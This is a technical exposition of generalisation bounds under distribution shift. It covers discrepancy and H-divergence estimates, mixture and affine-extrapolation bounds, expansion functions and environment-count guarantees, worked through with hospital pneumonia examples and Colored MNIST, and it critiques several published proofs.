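The classifier "always 0" has source error 0 and target error 0.51. It is also the best joint hypothesis, with λ = 0.51, so the bound with λ is exactly 0.51. In the bound of Mansour and colleagues, h_S is "always 0" and h_T is "always 1". The classifier is the same as h_S, so their disagreement is 0. The target risk of h_T is 0.49, and h_S and h_T disagree everywhere. The bound is therefore 0.49 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.49, which is vacuous.

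If 49% of target patients had pneumonia instead of 51%, "always 0" would be best in both environments and both bounds would be 0.49. This shift of two percentage points changes the bound of Mansour and colleagues by 1 and the other bound by 0.02. The bound of Mansour and colleagues changes more because it depends on which hypothesis is best in each environment. When two very different hypotheses are almost equally good, a tiny change in the labels can change which one is best.

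### Estimating a divergence with a domain classifier

To use either bound, a learner has to estimate the discrepancy distance from samples. Ben-David and colleagues reduce a closely related problem to ordinary classification. The learner takes the same number of patients from each hospital, ignores their diagnoses, and labels patients from the first hospital 0 and those from the second 1. It then trains a classifier c from H to predict these labels. If c separates the two groups well, the hospitals differ in a way that classifiers in H can detect.

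The conversion from error rate to divergence is exact. Write Ŝ and T̂ for the proportions in the two samples. The error rate of c is

ε = ½ [ Ŝ(c = 1) + T̂(c = 0) ] = ½ [ 1 − ( T̂(c = 1) − Ŝ(c = 1) ) ],

so T̂(c = 1) − Ŝ(c = 1) = 1 − 2ε. The classifier with the smallest error therefore picks out the set with the largest difference in probability. The H-divergence is twice that difference:

d_H(Ŝ, T̂) = 2(1 − 2ε)

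The formula requires H to contain the opposite of each of its hypotheses, because the H-divergence uses the absolute difference. An error rate of ½, no better than guessing, gives a divergence of 0, and perfect separation gives 2.

The two groups must also have equal total weight. With 9,000 patients from one hospital and 1,000 from the other, a classifier that always predicts the larger hospital is wrong for 10% of patients. The formula would then give a divergence of 1.6 even if the hospitals were identical.

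Patients over seventy make up 10% of the first hospital's intake and 60% of the second's. A linear rule based only on age, which assigns everyone over seventy to the second hospital, misclassifies 10% of the first hospital's patients and 40% of the second's. Its average error rate is 0.25, so the formula gives a divergence of 1. Half of that, 0.5, is the total variation distance between the hospitals if they differ only in their share of patients over seventy.

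The discrepancy distance for linear rules is also 0.5 in that case. The class contains both the age rule and the rule that always outputs 0, and these disagree exactly on the older patients, so the distance is at least 0.5. It can never exceed the total variation, so it equals 0.5. The bound on the pneumonia classifier's error is therefore 0.538 + λ, no better than the bound from total variation. Considering only linear rules removes differences such as those in the ninth decimal place, but not a difference in age, because age is one of the measurements the rules use.

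### Why the estimate can be too small

The domain classifier is a single hypothesis from H, so its error rate measures the H-divergence. But the bound needs the HΔH-divergence, which compares the environments on regions where two hypotheses disagree. For linear rules in the plane, such a region is either a strip between two parallel lines or a pair of opposite wedges between two crossing lines. Ben-David and colleagues describe the general case as a network of two linear threshold units whose outputs feed a third unit.

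Using the H-divergence in place of the HΔH-divergence can make the bound false. Suppose the source is uniform on the first and last quarters of the interval from 0 to 1, the target is uniform on the middle half, and H contains the threshold classifiers and their opposites. The best domain classifier in H cuts at 0.25 and assigns everything to the right of it to the target. It misclassifies half the source inputs and no target inputs, so ε is 0.25 and half the H-divergence is 0.5.

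Suppose the correct label is 1 when x is at least 0.25, and the learner has chosen the threshold 0.75. These two rules disagree exactly on the middle half, so the learner's classifier makes no errors on the source and errs on every target input. Since λ is 0, half the H-divergence would limit the target error to 0.5, but the true error is 1. The discrepancy distance is 1, which gives the right limit.

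Computing either divergence exactly is also difficult, because it requires finding the domain classifier with the smallest possible error. It is easy, though, for thresholds on a single measurement. One sorts all the inputs by that measurement and tracks the difference between the shares of source and target inputs passed so far. The discrepancy distance between the samples is the largest value of this difference minus the smallest, because two thresholds disagree on the interval between them.

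No such shortcut is known for linear rules on many measurements. The number of errors stays constant under small changes in the weights and then jumps, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Ben-David and colleagues call the problem computationally intractable in general. Mansour and colleagues give a method that lists every way pairs of linear rules can divide the sample, but its running time grows like the number of points to the power 2d, where d is the number of measurements. For 20,000 patients and ten measurements, that is about 10^86.

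In practice, researchers train the domain classifier on a convex loss because any local minimum of such a loss is also a global minimum. The trained classifier may have a higher error rate than the best one in H, in which case the formula underestimates the divergence. Blitzer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell Amazon reviews of clothing from reviews of other products. They measured distance as one minus the classifier's average hinge loss, a convex substitute for the error rate. A distance of 0 means that the classifier cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly and with a margin. Kitchen appliances were closest to clothing, at 0.336, followed by electronics at 0.447, DVDs at 0.715 and books at 0.780.

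As Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, a valid bound needs an upper limit on the HΔH-divergence, but this procedure gives a lower limit. An imperfectly trained domain classifier underestimates the H-divergence between the samples, which is itself no larger than the HΔH-divergence if H contains a constant classifier. Both errors lower the estimate, so a low value is weak evidence that two environments are close. A high value is much better evidence that they differ, at least if the domain classifier also performs well on held-out inputs.

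The difficulty comes from the 0-1 loss more than from the supremum over pairs. For squared loss and linear functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most 1, two hypotheses w and w' differ on x by (u·x)², where u = w − w' has length at most 2. The mean of this in the source is uᵀM_S u, where the matrix M_S contains the average product of every two measurements. The largest difference between the environments is then

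disc(S, T) = 4 × (largest absolute eigenvalue of M_S − M_T),

which standard software computes at once for ten measurements. But squared loss does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the learner who gains an exact discrepancy has to accept the larger constants in the bound.

### How many examples the estimate needs

Even an exact optimiser would find only the divergence between two samples, which differs from the divergence between the hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues adapt a theorem of Kifer and colleagues to limit the difference. If H has VC dimension d and the learner has m' unlabelled inputs from each environment, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

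R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(Ŝ, T̂) + 4√( (2d ln(2m') + ln(2/δ)) / m' ) + λ.

For d = 10, m' = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator under the root is 20 × 9.90 + 3.69 = 201.8. The root is 0.142 and the whole term is 0.57. With these constants, ten thousand patients from each hospital are too few for a useful bound on an error rate, even if the samples look identical and λ is 0. Blitzer and colleagues use ln(4/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), which changes the whole term only in the third decimal place.

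The factor of 4 is twice as large as the argument requires. Ben-David and colleagues apply a lemma under which the divergence exceeds its estimate by at most 4 times the root. The bound contains only half the divergence, so a factor of 2 is enough, which reduces the allowance to 0.28 for the same sample.

| Unlabelled inputs from each environment | Sampling term as published | Sampling term with factor 2 |
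|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The published proof contains another slip, though a harmless one. Both Ben-David and colleagues and Mansour and colleagues state that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H, which is not true of every class. One counterexample has five inputs arranged in a circle, with H containing the classifiers that output 1 on no input, on all five, on any single input, or on any two neighbours. Any three inputs include two that are not neighbours, and no classifier in H outputs 1 on those two and 0 on the third. H therefore cannot produce all eight labellings of any three inputs, and its VC dimension is 2. But each of the 32 subsets of the five inputs is the set on which some two classifiers in H disagree, so HΔH has VC dimension 5.

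The sampling term still holds because its derivation depends only on the number of ways the class can label the sample. Each labelling from HΔH comes from two labellings from H, so the number of labellings from HΔH is at most the square of the number from H. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, which gives the 2d in the formula without any claim about the VC dimension of HΔH.

The bound above contains the true source risk. A learner who has only the training error must add the ordinary generalisation term, which is about 0.19 for d = 10 and 10,000 labelled records. Adding this to the corrected 0.28 brings the contribution from sampling error alone to 0.47.

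The numbers are far worse for rich classes. In their later experiments on reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear rules on 1,600 word counts, which have a VC dimension of 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. For 5,000 reviews, the published term is about 9.7. They left it out of their approximation, reasoning that the unlabelled samples were large, but warned that they had far too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers. They compared only the shape of the approximate bound, not its value, with the measured error.

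Mansour and colleagues use Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. Because the discrepancy distance satisfies the triangle inequality, one can go from S to its sample, from there to the target sample, and from there to T:

disc(S, T) ≤ disc(S, Ŝ) + disc(Ŝ, T̂) + disc(T̂, T)

The middle term is the estimate. Each outer term compares one environment with its own sample, and is small if pairs of hypotheses from H cannot fit random labels on that sample. For 0-1 loss, m source inputs and n target inputs, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

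disc(S, T) ≤ disc(Ŝ, T̂) + 4( C_S + C_T ) + 3√( ln(4/δ) / 2m ) + 3√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

Here C_S and C_T are the complexities of H on the two samples. Mansour and colleagues remark that a sharper version of one lemma reduces the 4 to 2. They also define complexity with a factor of 2/m where many authors use 1/m, so values computed with 1/m must be doubled before they are used in this bound.

With 10,000 inputs from each environment and δ = 0.05, the two square-root terms add up to about 0.09. The rest depends on the complexities, which can be much lower than the VC dimension implies if the inputs lie close together or the class is restricted to small weights. The learner can in principle measure the complexities by finding the best fit to random labels, but with 0-1 loss this is the same hard optimisation problem as before, and a poor optimiser again gives too small a value.

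### Which terms need target labels

The learner can compute some terms from source records and unlabelled target inputs, but each bound has at least one that requires target labels.

| Term | Data required | Available without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk R_S(h) | Labelled source records | Yes, up to sampling error |
| Discrepancy distance | Inputs from both environments | In principle; for most classes only a lower estimate |
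| VC sampling term | Sample sizes and the VC dimension of H | Yes |
| Disagreement of h and h_S in the source | Labelled source records | Yes, if the learner can find h_S |
| Joint error λ | Labels from both environments | No |
| Best target risk R_T(h_T) | Labelled target records | No |
| Disagreement of h_S and h_T | Labelled target records, to find h_T | No |
| Labelled discrepancy | Labels from both environments | No |

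Source labels give a lower limit on λ, because h* cannot have a smaller source risk than the best hypothesis in H, but they give no useful upper limit. If someone reversed every diagnosis at the second hospital and left the measurements alone, the learner's data would be the same, but a classifier with 10% target error would have 90%. No calculation from those data can distinguish the two cases, so a guarantee without target labels requires an assumption about λ.

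Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same across products. Zhao describes a more recent approach, testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled source records and unlabelled target inputs, and must either output a classifier with low target risk or reject the target sample. It decides using a test based on the discrepancy. Rejection protects the learner from shifts that are detectable in the inputs, but not from the reversed diagnoses, which would leave every input unchanged.

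A few labelled target records would give an upper limit on λ. For any hypothesis g in H, λ is at most R_S(g) + R_T(g), so the learner can choose g in advance and measure its error on source and target data. But as Ben-David and colleagues observe, anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

They use the bound for a different purpose when some target labels exist, to decide how much weight the source records deserve. The learner minimises α times the target training error plus 1 − α times the source training error. For any h, this weighted risk differs from the target risk by (1 − α)|R_S(h) − R_T(h)|, which is at most

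(1 − α)( disc(S, T) + λ ).

Raising α reduces this bias but increases the sampling error, because the result then depends more on the few target records. The best α balances the bias against the sampling error.

Ben-David and colleagues work out the balance approximately, ignoring constants and logarithms. Let A be the sum of the discrepancy distance, its sampling term and λ. Once the number of labelled target records reaches about d/A², the best α is 1, meaning the learner should ignore the source records, however many there are. This threshold is about 3,130 labelled target reviews for their linear rules on reviews (d = 1,601, A = 0.715) and 275 patients for linear rules on ten measurements (d = 11, A = 0.2).

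## From differences among training environments to an environment never seen

In domain generalisation, a learner can estimate the discrepancy between any two training environments, such as two hospitals, but not between a training environment and the target. It therefore needs an assumption that relates the discrepancies it can estimate to those it can't. The three main assumptions in the literature are that the target is close to a mixture of the training environments, that differences grow by a limited amount from seen to unseen environments, or that the target continues a trend already visible in training.

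### Weighting several sources

Let S_1, ..., S_N be the training environments and R_i(h) the risk of h in S_i. The bound with the joint error holds for each of them separately. Multiplying each bound by a weight π_i, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and adding them up gives

R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i [ R_i(h) + disc(S_i, T) + λ_i ].

One can also pool the environments first. The mixture S_π draws a patient from S_i with probability π_i, so the risk of h in it is Σ π_i R_i(h), and the bound becomes

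R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(h) + disc(S_π, T) + λ_π.

Pooling never increases the discrepancy term, and can reduce it when differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 35% of the target's patients are over seventy, compared with 10% and 60% at the two training hospitals, and nothing else differs. For linear rules, each training hospital is at distance 0.25 from the target, so the weighted average of the distances is 0.25. But an equal mixture of the two hospitals has the same intake as the target, so its distance is 0.

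By contrast, the joint error λ_π is at least as large as the weighted average of the λ_i, because a single hypothesis must do well in the target and all the training hospitals together, whereas each λ_i may come from a different hypothesis.

Both bounds hold for every choice of weights, but the learner cannot pick the best weights because they depend on T. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes the discrepancy term in such a bound as the extent to which a combination of sources can approximate the target. No amount of source data can determine this, because it depends on the target.

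### Targets in or near the convex hull

The *convex hull* of the training environments is the set of all their mixtures. In *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, Albuquerque and colleagues (2019) built their theory on a lemma that if no two training environments are more than ε apart, then no two mixtures in their convex hull are more than ε apart either.

The proof takes one line. Let P have weights π_i and Q have weights ρ_j, and let f be any function over which the discrepancy takes its supremum. Then

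E_P f − E_Q f = Σ_i Σ_j π_i ρ_j ( E_{S_i} f − E_{S_j} f ),

which is an average of differences between training environments, each of them at most ε.

If the target lies in the hull, its distance from every training environment is therefore at most ε, a number the learner can estimate. For a target outside the hull, let γ be its distance from the nearest mixture, and let π be the weights of that mixture. The triangle inequality bounds the distance from S_i to T by ε + γ, and the weighted bound gives

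R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(h) + γ + ε + (a term for differences in the labelling rule).

The ε in this theorem comes from treating the sources one at a time. If the target is a mixture of the training environments, labels included, then its risk is the same mixture of their risks:

R_T(h) = Σ π_i R_i(h) ≤ max_i R_i(h).

The error rate on a mixture of the two hospitals can be calculated without the discrepancy or the joint error. The pneumonia classifier errs on 3.8% of patients at the first hospital and 12.8% at the second. The hospital where 35% of patients are older is an equal mixture of the two, so the classifier errs on 8.3% of patients there. Its error rate is at most 12.8% on any mixture. A learner needs ε only if the separate error rates are unavailable, for instance because someone kept only the average over all the records.

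In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) state separate bounds for targets inside and outside the hull. Their inside bound contains 2ε where the theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues with γ = 0 has ε, although they call theirs tighter. Their outside bound contains γ + ε, so it is smaller than their inside bound for targets just outside the hull. They also define the labelling rule of a mixture as the weighted average of the training rules, which is correct only if the environments share one rule. If some kinds of patient come only to the first hospital, that hospital's rule alone determines their labels in the mixture, whatever weight the second hospital has.

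A target lies in the hull if its population is a mixture of the training environments' populations. Mixing populations is different from interpolating a setting such as an angle. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from cats in photographs that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees, and tested them at other angles. For small rotations the error fell as the training set grew, but for large ones it could stop falling or start to rise. They explain the good results as interpolation within the training mixture. However, no mixture of upright photographs and photographs at 60 degrees contains a photograph at 30 degrees. A network may still do well at 30 degrees, and the discrepancy for its class may be small, but the lemma doesn't explain why.

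The hull is also small, with at most N − 1 dimensions for N training environments, however many measurements each patient has. The target lies outside the hull if any event is more common in the target than in every training environment, or less common than in all of them. A hospital where everyone is over seventy is outside the hull of the two hospitals above, and the classifier misclassifies 20% of its patients.

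*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) reuses the lemma and the nearest mixture in a new bound. It motivates the nearest mixture with a two-stage model in which an environment is drawn at random and then examples are drawn from it. But a randomly drawn environment need not fall in the hull of the few already seen. If six hospitals are drawn independently, the sixth has probability 2/3 of falling between the smallest and largest of the first five on any one continuous characteristic. With ten independent characteristics, the probability that it does so on all of them is below 2%.

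There is also a tradeoff between the two distances in the theorem. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization* recommends diverse data or strong augmentation, which enlarges the hull and can bring the target inside it, lowering γ. The same derivation gives a reason to choose features that make the training environments hard to tell apart, which lowers ε. If ε reaches 0, the hull has shrunk to a single distribution, as far as the class can detect. γ is then the distance from that distribution to the target, and nothing in the training data limits it.

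### A Wasserstein distance to a mixture

A recent version of the mixture bound uses the Wasserstein distance W in place of the discrepancy. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove that for every choice of weights

R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(h) + L · W(T, S_π),

where L limits how fast the loss can change as the features of an input change. The loss divided by L is 1-Lipschitz, so the bound follows from the definition of W, and as before it does not cover the 0-1 loss. The distance must also take labels into account, or it would miss reversed diagnoses.

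The learner has access to the training risks and can in principle limit L, but it cannot observe the distance W(T, S_π) or the weights that would minimize that distance.

Yeom and colleagues hold out one training environment at a time and compare it with a mixture of the others, which gives them a quantity they can minimise. They divide the difference into a change in how common each label is and a change in the features of examples with a given label. The first part is easy to compute when both environments are labelled. If pneumonia rises from 20% of patients to 40%, and the classifier errs on 10% of pneumonia patients and 5% of the rest, this part is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03.

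Yeom and colleagues bound the second part, an average of Wasserstein distances, by the sum of three quantities: a training loss that pulls together the features of examples with the same label, the scatter of the features within the training environments, and the diameter of the feature space. But a Wasserstein distance can never exceed the diameter, because no probability mass has to move farther than that. Since the other two quantities are never negative, the inequality holds whatever the network has learned, and minimising the training loss cannot bring the bound below the diameter. Yeom and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and their method may well be good, but this inequality does not explain its accuracy.

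### Differences that grow in a controlled way

A classifier can still work well on a target far outside the hull if the features it uses stay stable. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned this into an assumption about features. A feature φ here is a single number computed from the input. They define three things.

- The *variation* V(φ) over a set of environments is the largest distance between the distributions of φ in any two of them, among examples with the same label.
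- The *informativeness* of φ measures how far its distributions for different labels lie apart. It takes the smallest such distance over the training environments and averages over pairs of labels.
- An *expansion function* s is an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x that tends to s(0) = 0 as x tends to 0.

The problem is learnable, in their sense, if some s and some threshold δ exist such that every feature with informativeness of at least δ satisfies

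V(φ over all environments) ≤ s( V(φ over the training environments) ).

The condition at zero imposes most of the restriction. An informative feature that does not vary across the training environments cannot vary in the target either, and one that varies a little in training can vary only moderately in the target.

The simplest resulting bound concerns a classifier for two labels that compares one sufficiently informative feature φ with a threshold. Ye and colleagues assume that every label is equally common in all environments. Among patients with a given diagnosis, the classifier errs on an event that depends only on φ, and the probability of that event can change by at most the total variation between the two distributions of φ. Hence, for every training environment,

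R_T(h) ≤ R_i(h) + s( V(φ over the training environments) ).

This bound contains no supremum over a hypothesis class. Its price is an assumption about environments nobody has seen.

Ye and colleagues prove two versions of the bound for networks. The first covers a final layer that is linear in d features and a loss that is a sum over the outputs. Each output then depends on one linear combination of the features, and the excess risk is at most a constant times s(V), where V is now the largest variation of any linear combination. The second version allows any final layer but raises s(V) to the power α²/(α + d)², where α describes how quickly the density of the features and its Fourier transform decay. Their networks have d = 2,048. The power is ¼ if α is also 2,048, but about 0.002 if α is 100, which turns an s(V) of 0.01 into 0.99 before any constant is applied.

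Ye and colleagues use an example to justify taking the largest variation over all linear combinations of the d features, rather than over the features one by one, but the example does not show what they intend. It has two features and labels y = ±1. The features are Gaussian with variance 1, and their means are (4y, 4y) in the first environment and (4y, −4y) in the second. Ye and colleagues observe that each feature alone has the same distribution in both environments, although the joint distributions barely overlap. This is true only if one ignores the label. Among examples with y = 1, the second feature has mean 4 in one environment and −4 in the other, so its variation, as they define it, is above 0.999.

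The conclusion is still correct. Suppose both features take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, regardless of the label, and are always equal in the first environment and always opposite in the second. Each feature has the same distribution in both environments, so its variation is 0. Their sum is ±2 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so its variation is 1.

Considering all linear combinations makes the informativeness condition harder to meet, because the theorems set the threshold δ to the informativeness of the least informative combination. Suppose there are two labels and at least two features, and that in some training environment the features are Gaussian with the same covariance for both labels. Then a combination at right angles to the difference of the two means has the same distribution for both labels, so its informativeness is 0. δ is therefore 0, and the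 expansion function must cover even uninformative features.

Measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that a feature's variation across training environments often cannot bound its variation once an unseen environment is included. They trained thousands of networks on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, and plotted how much about two million features varied across the training styles against how much they varied across all four. When δ, the minimum informativeness a feature needs to be counted, was 0, no expansion function could give such a bound, because some uninformative features hardly varied in training but varied a great deal in the unseen style. A function did exist when δ was at least 0.15. The plot requires images from the unseen style, which a learner would not have.

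They also prove a lower bound, using a stable feature with mean y√t and an unstable one with mean ay, both with variance 1. The value of a is ±√(t/2) in the two training environments and ±√(kt/2) in the two unseen ones, so k controls the expansion. With t = 1 and k = 4, a classifier that gives the stable feature twice the weight of the unstable one has a worst training error of 28.2% and a worst unseen error of 39.7%. A classifier that ignores the unstable feature has an error of 15.9% in every environment. In general, the excess in this construction is at least a constant times s(V).

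However, the lower bound uses a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure variation, while the upper bounds use total variation, so the published theorems do not match directly. For small variations, one can resolve this mismatch by measuring the same construction in total variation, where the excess is again proportional to s(V).

The assumption fails if a feature differs across environments but does not vary at all among the training environments. Ye and colleagues give an example in which images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one in every training environment, while the colours are swapped in the other environments. The background colour is perfectly informative, and its variation is 0 in training and 1 overall. Since s(0) must be 0, no expansion function fits, and the training data cannot show whether the task is about the background or the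 object.

In practice nobody knows s. Ye and colleagues therefore choose among trained networks by subtracting a multiple of the average variation of the features from the validation accuracy. They estimate the multiple from the spread of the two quantities. On three image benchmarks, networks chosen this way had an average accuracy in the unseen environment 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points higher than networks chosen by validation accuracy alone. As the two coins show, the average variation is not the quantity in the theorem, so the gain supports penalising variation more than it supports the bound.

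### Affine extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the same fact as the convex-hull argument: risk is linear in the distribution. If T = Σ w_i S_i with weights that sum to 1, then

R_T(h) = Σ w_i R_i(h),

and the proof does not require the weights to be positive. Combinations with negative weights are called affine. They continue the line from one environment through another and out on the far side.

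The hospital for the elderly lies on such a line. All of its patients are over seventy, and 1 = −0.8 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.6, so its weights are −0.8 and 1.8. The formula then gives an error rate of 1.8 × 12.8% − 0.8 × 3.8% = 20%, which is correct. Extrapolating further is meaningless, because a hospital with more than 100% older patients would need a negative number of younger ones. Krueger and colleagues call distributions with such negative values quasiprobability distributions.

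The learner does not know the weights, so Krueger and colleagues assume only that none is below some number w_min, which is zero or negative. The worst case gives every environment the weight w_min and adds all the remaining weight to the one with the highest risk. With N training environments,

R_T(h) ≤ (1 − N·w_min) · max_i R_i(h) + w_min · Σ R_i(h).

With w_min = 0, this is the convex-hull bound, the largest training risk. With two environments and w_min = −7, it is 8 times the larger risk minus 7 times the smaller, or equivalently the larger risk plus 7 times the gap between them. The bound holds for each h separately and uses only that h's training risks, with no supremum over a class and no joint error. The labelling rule may change between environments as long as it changes along the same line.

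The assumption fails when the target differs from the training environments in a way that they do not differ from one another. If both training hospitals have the same share of older patients, no weighted combination of them has a different share. Each additional training environment adds at most one direction in which the combinations can vary.

As w_min becomes more negative, the gap between the training risks matters more than their level, so minimising this bound may produce a worse classifier in the easier environment just to make the risks equal. Equal risks are the wrong goal when one hospital's diagnoses are noisier than another's, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such a hospital from one where the classifier is badly fitted.

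### Colored MNIST worked through

We can compute all these bounds by hand for Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) built from images of handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They give the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1, then reverse each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They colour each digit red or green according to its final label, but use the opposite colour with probability e. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives e as 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

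The labelling rule changes with the environment e, since a red digit is likely to have label 1 in training and unlikely to at test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) points out that this is not covariate shift, then constructs a variant that does have covariate shift.

Let A be the distribution in which colour always matches the label and B the one in which it never does. Then P_e = (1 − e)A + eB, and

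−7 P_0.1 + 8 P_0.2 = (−6.3 + 6.4)A + (−0.7 + 1.6)B = 0.1A + 0.9B = P_0.9.

The test environment is an exact affine combination of the training environments, and for every classifier

R_T(h) = R_1(h) + 8( R_2(h) − R_1(h) ).

An ideal classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the three environments. An ideal classifier that uses only shape recognises every digit, so it errs exactly when the label has been reversed, which happens with probability 0.25 in every environment. These rates are calculated from the definition of the dataset, not measured on trained networks.

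The labelled discrepancy between the training environments is the largest value of |R_2(h) − R_1(h)|, which equals 0.1 times the difference between the risks of h under B and under A. It can't exceed 0.1, and the colour classifier attains 0.1. For any class that contains this classifier, the discrepancy from the first training environment to the test environment is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the bound is

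R_T(h) ≤ R_1(h) + 0.8.

For the colour classifier, the bound is 0.9, equal to the classifier's true error. For the shape classifier, it is 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05, which is vacuous, although that classifier's true error has not changed. The 0.8 is a supremum, so it reflects the colour classifier's instability even when the bound is applied to the stable shape classifier.

The bound for unlabelled data is no better. Colour and shape disagree on a fraction 0.25 + 0.5e of the images, so the discrepancy distance from the first training environment to the test environment is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The shape classifier attains the joint error of 0.5. The bound is therefore R_1(h) + 0.9, which is 1.0 for the colour classifier and 1.15 for the shape classifier.

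The expansion function does much better here. Ye and colleagues show that the variation of every feature in this family is proportional to the largest difference in e, so s(x) = (0.8/0.1)x = 8x. The colour classifier's output has variation 0.1 in training, and the shape classifier's output has variation 0.

| Bound on test error | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True test error | 0.90 | 0.25 |
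| Largest training risk, if the test environment were in the hull | 0.20 (false) | 0.25 |
| Labelled discrepancy, multiplied by 8 | 0.90 | 1.05 (vacuous) |
| Discrepancy distance plus joint error | 1.00 (vacuous) | 1.15 (vacuous) |
| Expansion function with slope 8, applied to the classifier's output | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Affine extrapolation with w_min = −7 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The two bounds in the last rows are exact for both classifiers because they use how much each classifier varies in training, rather than how much the worst member of the class varies. They are not exact for every classifier. A classifier that always predicts against the colour has training errors of 0.9 and 0.8 and a test error of 0.1, but affine extrapolation gives a bound of 8 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.8 = 1.6. The worst case uses the weights 8 and −7 instead of −7 and 8, which corresponds to a colour that contradicts the label with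 probability −0.6.

The choice of bound also changes which classifier a learner would pick. Under the largest training risk, it would pick the colour classifier, whose risk is 0.20 against 0.25 for the shape classifier. With affine extrapolation, the colour classifier's bound is 0.2 + 0.1·|w_min|, which exceeds the shape classifier's 0.25 when w_min is below −0.5. Allowing for environments slightly beyond e = 0.25 is therefore enough for the learner to pick shape, without having to guess w_min = −7.

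A numerical guarantee for the test environment needs the factor 8, which comes from knowing that e is 0.9 there. Someone who saw only the training environments would have no reason to choose 8 over 2, the factor for e = 0.3.

Extrapolation multiplies sampling error as well. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* uses 30,000 images in each training environment. If a learner measured the shape classifier's error on that many fresh images from each environment, the standard error would be 0.0025 for each measured rate but about 0.027 for the extrapolated value 8R̂_2 − 7R̂_1. If the training environments were closer together, with e equal to 0.10 and 0.11, the weights would be −79 and 80 and the standard error would be about 0.28, which is larger than the error rate being estimated.

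## Guarantees from the number of training environments

Every bound so far concerns a particular target and needs an assumption about how that target relates to the training environments. Another approach treats environments as random draws from a distribution over environments and bounds a model's error in the next draw, rather than in a particular target. Blanchard and colleagues formulated the problem this way in 2011. Their motivating case, according to *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025), was flow cytometry, a technique for measuring single cells. Each patient's sample has its own distribution of cells, so each patient is an environment. The task is to label the cells of a new patient, for instance as lymphocytes or not.

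Let Q be the distribution over environments. The learner has N training environments drawn independently from Q, and the target T is one more draw. Since T is random, so is R_T(h), and its mean over Q is the average risk, R̄(h). Environments may differ in any way, including in their labelling rules.

This guarantee relies on random sampling instead of the discrepancy. If the target comes from the same distribution Q as the training environments, we don't need to know how far it lies from any of them. But the hospitals that share their records are often large research centres, and a rural clinic is not a random draw from that population. If targets come from another distribution Q', the average risk can be higher by as much as the total variation between Q and Q', by the same argument as for two environments. This distance can't be estimated from the training environments alone, because they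 are all drawn from Q.

### One fixed hypothesis

Suppose someone fixes the pneumonia classifier in advance and knows its exact risk at each of N hospitals. These N risks are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean R̄(h). Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of N such numbers falls short of their mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

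R̄(h) ≤ (1/N) Σ R_i(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

At 95% confidence the added term is 0.55 for 5 hospitals and 0.12 for 100. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 15,000.

More records per hospital do not reduce this term. They reduce the noise within each hospital but not the variation between hospitals, so five hospitals provide only five draws from Q, even with a million records each. The bound also holds with the error rate on a few fresh records, or even one, in place of each exact risk, because that error rate also lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R̄(h).

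The inequality allows for the worst distribution of risks, but with 5 hospitals it is not very loose. Suppose the classifier made no errors at any of the 5. If it failed completely at 45% of all hospitals and made no errors elsewhere, a random sample of 5 would include none of the failing hospitals with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So we cannot rule out an average risk of 0.45. With no errors at 100 hospitals, the highest average risk we could not rule out in this way would be only about 0.03.

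### Choosing after seeing the environments

If the learner picks h after looking at the N hospitals, h may fit them by chance, just as it could fit the records by chance. For example, it may rely on a laboratory habit that all N happen to share. With K candidates, the probability that the inequality fails for at least one is at most K times the bound for a single candidate, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ). For a thousand candidates, the added term rises to 0.995 with 5 hospitals and to 0.22 with 100.

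Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, extend this to infinite classes. With m records from each environment, every h in H satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R̄(h) ≤ (average training error) + 2C_mN + 2C_N + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2mN) ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where C_k is the Rademacher complexity of H on k examples. There is no discrepancy in the bound and no joint error. The terms with mN shrink as records accumulate, but the other two shrink only with the number of environments.

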